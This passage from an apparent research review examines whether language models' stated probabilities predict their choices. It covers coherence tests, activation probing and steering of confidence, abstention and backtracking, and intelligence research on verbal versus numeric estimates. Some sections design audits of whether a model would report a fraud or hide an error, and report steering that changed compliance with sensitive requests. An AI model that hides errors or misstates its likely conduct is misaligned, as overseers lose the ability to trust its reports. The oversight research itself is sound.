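The variation between runs isn't all error, however. If one run writes 65% and another 80%, each number may be a fair guide to what that run would decide next. An auditor who wants to predict a particular run should therefore ask for the probability after that run has finished reasoning. Smolin and Wilder copy the reasoning into separate conversations, one for the number and one for each decision, so that the number can't influence the decision.

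### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

A model's decisions may fit its stated probability even if that probability conflicts with others it has stated. The axioms of probability require, for example, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Someone whose numbers break this rule can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of no rain, it should be willing to pay $1.10 in total for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, which loses 10 cents either way.

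Zhu and Griffiths found that models' probabilities were often incoherent in this sense. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs of questions, with one question asking whether a label applied to a text and the other whether it did not. The model's two stated probabilities should have summed to 100%, but the sum was off by 12.2 points on average. The error exceeded 10 points in only 11.9% of pairs, so a few very large errors seem to account for most of the average. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, was off by 6.4 points, about five times what its variation between repeats would produce.

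A more demanding check uses the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where z runs over all the possible states of some unknown. In an example from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a factory may or may not close, and a newspaper reporting on it may be careful or careless. The chance that the paper is careful is 25.8%. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. Its overall chance of closing must therefore be 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%. Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts.

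A model's numbers can agree with one another far more closely than with the facts, so their agreement doesn't show that the second digit is accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by only 1.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9, but GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off from the true probabilities by 0.34 in log-odds, or about 8 points near even odds. Part of that error arose because some problems described frequencies in words such as "usually", which the model had to turn into numbers.

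The weaker models differed in whether asking again would help. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between the two answers, about 6 points near even odds. Most of GLM's gap changed direction when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging answers across wordings would remove much of it. More of Gemini's gap stayed the same, and averaging can't remove that part.

A model's probabilities can look more coherent when it gives them in a single conversation than when it gives them in separate ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on forecasting questions. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the cases broke the rule being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the share of violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for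 Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, so percentages from one conversation that add up to 100% are weak evidence of a stable belief.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, examine how models change their probabilities when they get new evidence. Suppose a model gives a machine fault a 20% chance, and says that a certain noise would occur 60% of the time with the fault and 20% of the time without it. After the noise occurs, Bayes' rule gives the fault a probability of

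(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

If the model writes 60% instead of 43%, it contradicts its own earlier numbers. Chen and colleagues found that some ways of presenting evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led to changes that looked like a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task. They conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, so correct arithmetic based on them still produces errors. In the example, the noise might be much rarer without the fault than the model said, in which case 60% could be closer to the truth.

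Yamin and colleagues also tested the law of total probability, and the models that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on it. A stated probability can therefore be useful even if it breaks the axioms. But incoherence can still be a sign of error. In all seven models Potash tested, the answers that conflicted most with the model's other numbers also tended to be furthest from the truth. An auditor can look for such conflicts without knowing the right answer.

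### What a test about conduct would require

These studies are strong evidence that stated probabilities are connected to behaviour. In the best models, a probability stated in one conversation predicts decisions in others and contains most of the relevant information. But these probabilities concern diseases, hidden roles and survey results. None of the studies tested models' estimates of how likely they are to report a fraud or hide an error. For such actions, self-predictions made from a description have shown almost no relation to measured rates.

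There is also some reason to expect worse results when models state probabilities about their own actions. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models behave as if they weight the features of a choice differently, but have only limited ability to say which features drive their decisions. The probability a model states for its own action could leave out the features it fails to identify.

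Yamin and colleagues' design needs more than a new question to test a model's forecasts of its own actions. In the medical version, the decision doesn't affect whether the patient is ill. If the auditor treated whether the model reports a fraud as both the decision and the outcome, knowing the decision would mean knowing the outcome. The model would then fail sufficiency, however good its forecasts were, unless its stated probability already determined whether it would report.

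The auditor would instead need three separate conversations for each of several hundred varied fraud cases:

1. Ask the model how likely it is to report the fraud.
2. Ask for a decision that depends on this probability, such as whether to pay for a human investigator as a backup. The backup is worth its cost only if the model is likely enough to stay silent, so the auditor can vary the costs and offer matched threshold and betting versions.
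3. Put the model in the situation, with the tools it would really have, and record whether it reports.

The third conversation must not mention the forecast, the backup or any bet, because any of these could influence whether the model reports. Some cases should have thresholds on either side of the numbers the auditor cares about. For example, to find out whether 73% means something different from 70%, the auditor would need a case where the backup becomes worthwhile at about 72%.

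If one stated probability predicted the backup decisions well, the auditor would know that the model uses its forecasts of its own conduct to make other choices, but those forecasts could still be wrong. A model that always wrote "100%" and always declined the backup would pass the test of sufficiency even if it never reported a fraud, because its decisions would add no information beyond its stated probabilities. The auditor would therefore also have to compare the stated probabilities with the measured rates and check whether another model's stated probabilities predicted those rates equally well.

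## Evidence from inside the model

When a stated probability predicts a model's choices, a single internal signal may be shaping both. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes such a common cause from priming, in which the report affects the behaviour because it is still in the conversation when the model acts. Smolin and Wilder excluded priming by using separate conversations, but part of the agreement they found might come from the cases themselves. Researchers have to examine and change the model's computation to find a common cause.

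### Reading and changing activations

For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, its *activations*, and updates the list in each of its layers, usually a few dozen. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers. Researchers might record the activations h after a thousand answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and find the weights w and b for which

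P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

fits the marks best. They then test the probe on new answers.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A falling barometer predicts rain, yet moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. *Activation steering* is the equivalent of moving the needle. Researchers average the activations from high-confidence cases, subtract the average from low-confidence cases, and add the difference v to the activations while the model runs:

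h′ = h + αv

The factor α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. If behaviour changes with α, something in v causes the change, although v may contain more than confidence. Both methods require access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models.

### Where the stated number comes from

A model might compute its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it might evaluate an answer while finishing it and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, tested which happens, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, with trivia questions. They examined the model's activations at the line break right after the answer. Those activations can't depend on the later request for a confidence rating, because the model processes text from left to right.

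Steering at the line break changed the rating, while steering at the next token had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers didn't produce this drop, which suggests that the line break carries a confidence signal and not just the content of the answer.

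The activations at the line break contain information about confidence beyond how probable the answer's wording was. They explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. The rating also depends on information from other positions. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the line break while it wrote the rating, the rating's first token changed in about 21% of cases, compared with 10% when they blocked an irrelevant position.

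A model's stated confidence in an answer therefore comes at least partly from an internal state that existed before anyone asked for a number. The experiments did not test whether a similar state underlies a model's forecast of its own actions, such as the chance that it would report a fraud.

### Steering a model towards or away from abstention

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind also led two studies of whether internal confidence affects what a model does. The earlier one, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), treats abstention as a two-stage process in which the model forms some confidence in its best answer, then applies a threshold to decide whether to give it.

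GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and was then given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers measured its confidence in the first round from the probabilities of the answer tokens. This confidence predicted abstention in the second round much better than the question's difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and its chance of abstaining fell gradually as confidence rose, by about 12 points for ten more points of confidence.

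In the steering experiment, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28.2% of 500 questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

The effect is large, but it is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. The researchers built the steering direction by contrasting cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstain option with cases in which the preference was weak, so we should expect a push along that direction to change how often the model abstains. The 67% figure has a similar weakness, because the measure of confidence included the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the outcome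 the measure was supposed to explain. The experiment also doesn't connect abstention to the number a model states, since the researchers didn't use that number to build the direction.

The study's evidence on stated confidence is correlational. In all four models it tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the analysis controlled for token-based confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered could partly recover both measures, so the measures may be separate, imperfect readings of one richer state.

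The second stage worked less well. When the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it abstained more as the threshold rose. But when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the same prompt, so the researchers wrote 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. This fits the weak response to penalties in RiskEval.

### Does stated confidence track the truth or the choice?

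The later study, from June 2026, examines the stated number directly. In the first phase, a model answers a question and rates its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, the model sees its answer again and either commits to it, to be shown to a fictitious user, or replaces it with "I don't know". Kumaran could therefore compare how well the rating predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would commit to it.

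In the four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token-based confidence. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. Token-based confidence predicted both about equally well.

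That gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence reflects something other than correctness. Suppose a model's rating is a poor estimate of its chance of being right, and the model commits whenever the rating exceeds 80%. The rating will then predict commitment perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-based confidence explained. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether it was right (0.49).

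Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer. A persistent error in the model's estimate would explain the remainder equally well. A model that wrongly treats an answer as certain will state high confidence in it and later keep it because of the same error. Under either explanation, the stated confidence and the later choice share a source that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

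In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain, although it hadn't yet seen that option. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The decision probe reached 0.68 at the end of the question, just before the answer, so most of the signal appeared as the model produced its answer. All the confidence ratings combined predicted the decision less well than the activations did, by about 0.12, so the written number leaves out some of what the model is disposed to do. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 wrote "100" more than 98% of the time, an extreme case of clustering on round numbers.

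Kumaran then built a steering direction from high and low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token-based confidence. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. This is causal evidence that a signal behind the stated number affects whether the model abstains, but not that writing the number does, which Kumaran explicitly doesn't claim.

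### Steering the number and the choice together

The most direct test of whether a model's stated probability and its choice share a cause is to shift its activations along one direction and see whether both change. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using a direction they built without stated confidence. They wrote conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. The direction runs from the activations before the model satisfies the rule to those just after.

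When Qwen was partway through a competition mathematics problem, a push towards success made it more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it would get the problem right. The push also made Qwen less likely to backtrack, which means interrupting its reasoning with words like "Wait" and changing course. When the researchers asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, the push made "yes" less likely, so it didn't just make the model more agreeable.

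*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in three larger reasoning models. These models keep checking answers they have already reached. They proposed an answer about eight times per run, though about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer. After each proposal, the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, and they built a confidence direction from the high and low ratings. In Olmo 3 32B, pushing towards low confidence made the next word 36 percentage points more likely to begin a backtrack, and pushing towards high confidence made it 22 points less likely.

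The link was weaker in reverse. A direction built from the difference between stopping and backtracking controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did, but it moved Olmo's stated confidence by only 1.1 points between the two extremes, compared with 4.7. Stated confidence and the choice to backtrack therefore share only part of their cause. Without steering, the correlation between the stated rating and whether the model stopped at that answer was 0.15 overall and 0.22 within a single run. The highest possible values were a little under 0.6, because most proposals don't end a run. Stated confidence can therefore be a poor guide to what the model does next, even where the two have a common cause.

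The table compares the five steering experiments.

| Study | Source of the steering direction | Stated confidence moved? | Choice moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | High- and low-confidence answers | Yes | Not tested |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Strong and weak preference for answering over abstaining | Not tested | Yes, abstention |
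| Kumaran | Stated confidence, minus the part shared with token-based confidence | Not reported | Yes, abstention |
| Jiang and colleagues | Text before and after a successful guess | Yes | Yes, backtracking |
| Cheng and colleagues | High and low stated confidence | Yes | Yes, backtracking |

The shared signal might be a general assertiveness instead of an estimate of success. Pushing Qwen towards success also made it write code with fewer comments. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen to prefer an arbitrary word from a list, then told them to use it in the names of functions and variables. These copies, too, wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if they were more confident in their solutions. If an arbitrary word can raise the signal, the signal is unlikely to be accurate to the nearest percentage point.

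### When the choice forms

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they act, so the point at which someone asks for the probability of an action matters. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,276 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a simple game. The model sees a text map and moves one square at a time to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers cut off its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose one of the four directions immediately, and recorded the probability of each direction.

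The action the model eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. By the final quarter it was 0.92. Okcu and colleagues define the point of commitment as the earliest point after which the favoured action never changes. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes in the favoured action. The probabilities rose in almost the same way before the reasoning first mentioned an action as a decision, so the model wasn't just repeating what it had already written down. This gradual rise resembles Skyrms's model of deliberation.

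A model asked for a probability before it reasons therefore answers before it has made its choice. It can predict where its reasoning will lead, but it can't report a decision it hasn't made. This is another reason to ask for the probability only after the reasoning, in a copy of the conversation, as Smolin and Wilder did.

The copy matters because the text of the reasoning strongly affects the choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the second-favourite action was correct, the model switched to that action every time if the eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability had reached 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the favourite in only 9.6% of cases. The researchers didn't insert probabilities, but a "73%" written partway through the reasoning could plausibly influence the choice too.

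These results come from one model playing on one small map. A decision about reporting fraud might form much earlier if training has given the model a firm rule, or later if the facts are complicated. The 0.35 is also the chance that the model would take the action if it had to act immediately. The chance that it will do so after thinking could be different, because a model could be undecided at the start and still reach the same conclusion every time.

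In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a behaviour was after thinking by having four open models repeatedly finish their reasoning from the same point. They tested six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some of ten runs but not in others. Choices on a fixed prompt therefore vary more here than in Foster's letter task.

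They also report that small changes in wording can affect what the model does. In one example, the model complied with a sensitive request 70% of the time after one opening sentence and 40% of the time after another. The two sentences differed mainly in whether they began with "Okay" or "Alright". Each figure comes from only ten runs, though, and a gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

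### What probes pick up that words leave out

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't state. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Probes of the activations could tell the corrupted problems from the clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. The models without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their answers. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the scores fell at two extreme values, with about the same error rate at each.

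The same probes couldn't predict whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53 in all five versions of the models. Each figure is imprecise because the models solved at most 31% of the problems even without a planted error, which left few right answers to spoil. But the agreement across models makes a strong relationship unlikely. A developer who used such a probe as an alarm would learn that something was wrong with the input, but not whether it would spoil the answer.

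Kortukov and colleagues had more success because they trained their probes on the outcome they wanted to predict. The probes identified the more likely behaviour from the activations after each sentence of reasoning, with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse early in the reasoning, so a probe that can recognise a refusal in the text can't necessarily predict one.

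These results aren't fairly comparable with the correlation of 0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found for models' forecasts of their own conduct. The probes learned from many recorded outcomes and could use the reasoning in progress, while the models forecast their behaviour from a description, without such training. Kortukov and colleagues didn't ask the models for stated probabilities. They also compared the probes only with random guesses and the average rate, so a classifier given the written reasoning might have done as well.

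Neither study shows that the signal its probes detect causes the behaviour. Goel and colleagues had the models recompute the corrupted step, which stopped the probe from firing in most cases but didn't make the final answers more accurate overall. Kortukov and colleagues did change behaviour by generating several candidates for each sentence and keeping the one their probe scored highest or lowest. In one model, this lowered compliance with sensitive requests from 70% to 29% or raised it to 90%. But they used the probe only to choose among texts, so the chosen text itself could have caused the change.

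Okcu and colleagues tested in a single experiment whether a signal that can be read from a model's activations also affects its choice. They could read how settled the model was on an action with a correlation of 0.77, but steering the activations towards a particular action succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens with those from another decision redirected the choice in 20.8% of cases. A better-chosen edit might work, so these results don't prove that the signal has no effect on the choice. The causal evidence they found is for the influence of the written reasoning.

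Probes also can't yet give more precise probabilities than the model itself does. Kortukov and colleagues' probes missed the measured probability by 10 to 20 points on average for behaviours such as refusal, and by 20 to 30 on multiple-choice questions. Some of that error comes from the measurements, since each probability was estimated from ten runs. If the true chance is 50%, even a perfect forecast would miss the measured value by about 12 points on average. Training a probe on more precisely measured probabilities would take many more runs, and for a rare act such as hiding a fraud, most of those runs would contain no example of it.

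## What intelligence research found about writers and readers of numeric estimates

How much harm false precision does depends partly on the reader. Intelligence agencies have argued about this since the 1950s, because officials, whom the agencies call *consumers*, may send soldiers into danger based on analysts' judgments about events the analysts can't observe. Most of the research compares numbers with words, such as "65%" with "likely", to test the worry that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. That worry also applies to language models.

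### Kent's odds and the analysts' objections

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. The lowest odds they gave were 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20, so they had approved the phrase while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

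A better-known case came ten years later, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. President Kennedy approved the plan and the landing failed, but nobody can show that he would have decided differently if he had been given a number.

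Kent wanted analysts to keep using words but to give each one fixed odds:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Sherman Kent, the best-known advocate of odds in intelligence, also worried about false precision. He and a colleague started with eleven phrases for different levels of probability, but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't recover exact odds from a phrase anyway. Even the shorter table they settled on has a gap, with no phrase for a probability of 15%.

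Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general impression of likelihood. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The CIA did not adopt his table. Wark's survey, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supported Kent's diagnosis. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

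*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a count in which only 4% of 379 declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994 contained numeric probabilities. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. By 2015 it was telling its analysts not to use them. A US estimate from 2007 explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

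Alan Barnes, who ran a Canadian intelligence unit, heard similar objections when he asked his analysts for numbers. Dhami reports that they found it hard to calculate a figure for events of this kind, feared that it would suggest false precision, and worried that managers could use numbers to score their performance. Being able to score estimates is a good reason for a consumer to want numbers, since nobody can score a phrase like "a serious possibility".

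### The official vocabulary

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which relied on mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, several agencies adopted standard vocabularies much like Kent's. The American one is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (ICD 203). Analysts must choose their terms from one of two sets. The table shows the ranges from *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026). The last column gives a reader's average error, in percentage points, if the reader assumes the midpoint and the intended values are spread evenly over the range.

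| First set | Second set | Range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 3.8 |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 6.3 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 2.5 |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 6.3 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 3.8 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 1.0 |

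An analyst who estimates a probability of 73% and one who estimates 57% both have to write "likely", so a reader who would act only above 70% can't tell the two estimates apart. For most forecasters, rounding to these categories reduced accuracy only slightly, raising the median error score in the forecasting tournament by 0.9%.

Readers also have to understand the probability terms as they are officially defined. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writer had in mind. They measured overlap by dividing the part of the scale that the reader's range shared with the official range by the total span of both. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 points with the official 5–20%, out of a total span of 19, which is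 an overlap of 53%.

| How readers saw the official range | Average overlap | Best guess inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half the readers opened the table or the pop-up, although the instructions pointed out the pop-up. Showing the range beside the word worked much better, but about one in five best guesses still fell outside that range. Readers disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely", with standard deviations of 21 and 13 percentage points.

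Analysts may not share the official meanings either. Dhami describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts used 170 different phrases for probabilities, and another in which Canadian and British analysts gave "very likely" and "almost certain" meanings too similar to tell apart.

### Do numbers make officials reckless?

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) derived testable predictions from the fear of false rigour. If numbers make weak evidence look strong, officials who receive them should be more willing to support a risky action and less willing to wait for more information. Numbers might also exaggerate the effect of analysts' assessments, making good prospects look better and bad ones worse.

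The experiment used three scenarios, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Most of the 407 participants were military officers at about the rank of colonel, and the other officials included civilians from intelligence and foreign affairs. Participants were randomly assigned to read the probabilities in words or as percentages, and then rated their support for the action, and for waiting, on a seven-point scale. The table shows the change in support for acting when percentages replaced words.

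| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | All three, in optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions | −0.10, not significant |
| 199 officials, Air University | Neutral hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people recruited online | All three, in all versions | −0.45 |

No group became more willing to act overall, and numeric estimates also made participants more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. That rise and the drop in support for action there were each about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Support for action fell most in the neutral scenarios rather than the pessimistic ones, so the effect was not simply an exaggeration of the analysts' message.

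For officials, the evidence of greater caution comes mainly from the neutral hostage rescue scenario. It was the only scenario tested at Air University, and the only one of nine combinations at the War College that showed a significant change (−0.92). In that scenario, analysts gave a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and an 80% chance of rescuing them alive if they were, so the overall chance of success was 52%. A reader who sees only "likely" and "very likely" may not notice that the plan is barely more likely to succeed than to fail.

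The words may also have made the plan sound better than the numbers did. The researchers converted "likely" to 65% and "unlikely", which described the risk of harming civilians, to 35%. In Wintle and colleagues' study, people's best guesses averaged 73–75% for "likely" and 22–29% for "unlikely". If the officials read the words in the same way, those who saw words thought success was more probable and harm to civilians less probable than those who saw numbers did. The experiment can't show whether numbers made people more careful or just corrected an optimistic reading of the words. Both explanations count against the fear that numbers encourage recklessness.

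These results don't show that a reader can safely rely on a model's 73%. Both versions of the hostage scenario warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, while a model's percentage often comes without a warning. The percentages participants saw in that scenario were also multiples of five. The experiment compared numbers with words, so it can't show whether 73% would have misled anyone more than 70% or 75%.

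### What numbers do to the people who write them

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and 1,561 people online to estimate probabilities themselves. The 35 questions included whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether Syria's president would be dead or out of the country within six months. About half of the participants answered in percentages, and the rest chose from seven phrases. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values.

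The officials who wrote numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap among the online participants was 11%. Officials' numbers were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for words converted into numbers, and this extra certainty statistically accounted for the gap. Other reasonable conversions reduced the officials' gap to between 6% and 11%, but it remained significant.

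Writing numbers seemed to hurt the weakest participants most. When the researchers left out the worst-scoring quarter, the gap among officials fell to 5%, and in the better half it was no longer significant. But the gap would narrow somewhat even if the harm were the same for everyone, because people who wrote numbers would then be overrepresented in the worst quarter.

The evidence therefore supports only part of the common worry, since using numbers made writers more overconfident but did not make readers reckless.

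A much larger survey found overconfidence in both numeric and verbal estimates. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. A stated difference of 80 points corresponded to a real difference of 25. If the same proportion held for small differences, moving from 70% to 73% would have reflected a change of about one point. When officials used words instead of numbers, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

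The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

Before taking the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading a page on how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it (lower is better). That is a large gain for so little effort, but it closed only about two fifths of the gap between the second group's score and the score for always writing 50%. Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution rather than better judgment about which statements were true. Each official took the survey once, so the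 study can't show whether the effect lasted.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that the statement in the question was true. For example, half of them might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two average estimates added up to 110%, which shows that people, like language models, can give incoherent probabilities.

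These surveys measured quick judgments, and finished intelligence can be better. Barnes and David Mandel scored 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence division and found the forecasts underconfident. Studies of American estimates have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. Review by colleagues and responsibility for the result may help, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether they do.

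### Blame, trust and ambiguity

An adviser who gives a number may fear looking foolish if the unlikely event happens. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this with a story about a financial adviser. The adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a percentage, and participants then learned what happened. They judged the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future. The experiment involved 258 people, and a repeat with 601 gave the same pattern:

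| Forecast | Stock rose | Stock fell |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Number more credible | Word more credible |
| High probability | No difference | No difference |

Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice a forecast seems to imply. "Unlikely" sounds like a warning not to buy, so the adviser gets credit if the stock falls and blame if it rises. "A 20% chance" is less clear as advice because it also draws attention to a possible gain. In the second experiment, the forecast's accuracy no longer predicted credibility once the analysis controlled for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out well.

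A reader who judges forecasters by single outcomes can reward the worse forecaster. In the same way, a user could drop a well-calibrated model after one unlucky result, or keep a badly calibrated one after a lucky run.

Words can affect decisions even when readers understand them as intended. In Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), *Words or Numbers?*, 200 people in Britain drew lottery tickets that paid 200 pence or nothing, and named the lowest price they would accept for each. When the chance of winning was 75%, a ticket was worth 150 pence on average. People who saw "75%" asked for 154 pence, and those who saw "likely" asked for 140. After statistical matching, people who took "likely" to mean about 75% asked for 23 pence less than those who saw the number. Only 51 people saw numbers, and the comparison without matching fell just short of statistical significance, so the size of the effect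 is uncertain.

The hostage experiment, in which words made people readier to take a risk, seems to show the opposite, possibly because the risks differed. A lottery ticket has a single risk, and its holder loses nothing if it doesn't win, while the rescue combined several risks, including civilian deaths. A vague phrase may make people value a simple prize less and overlook the dangers of a complicated plan. The two results don't support a general rule that either words or numbers make people more cautious.

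Numbers also didn't help people value small chances correctly. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning was worth 2 pence on average, but people who saw the chance written as "1%" asked for 75 pence. A developer who tells users that a model has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action shouldn't assume that they will weigh that risk correctly.

Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed the research and concluded that agencies should reconsider their reliance on words to express probability. Numbers are harder for analysts to produce, and readers who are poor at arithmetic may misunderstand them, but training and practice can reduce both problems. Dhami and Mandel argue that the ambiguity of words is inherent. The results on overconfidence fit their conclusion if analysts get feedback on their numbers, but give less support to using untrained people's percentages without adjustment.

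### People reading a model's answer

Most language model users see an explanation and perhaps a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", but no probability. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's accuracy from such text. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long superseded. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

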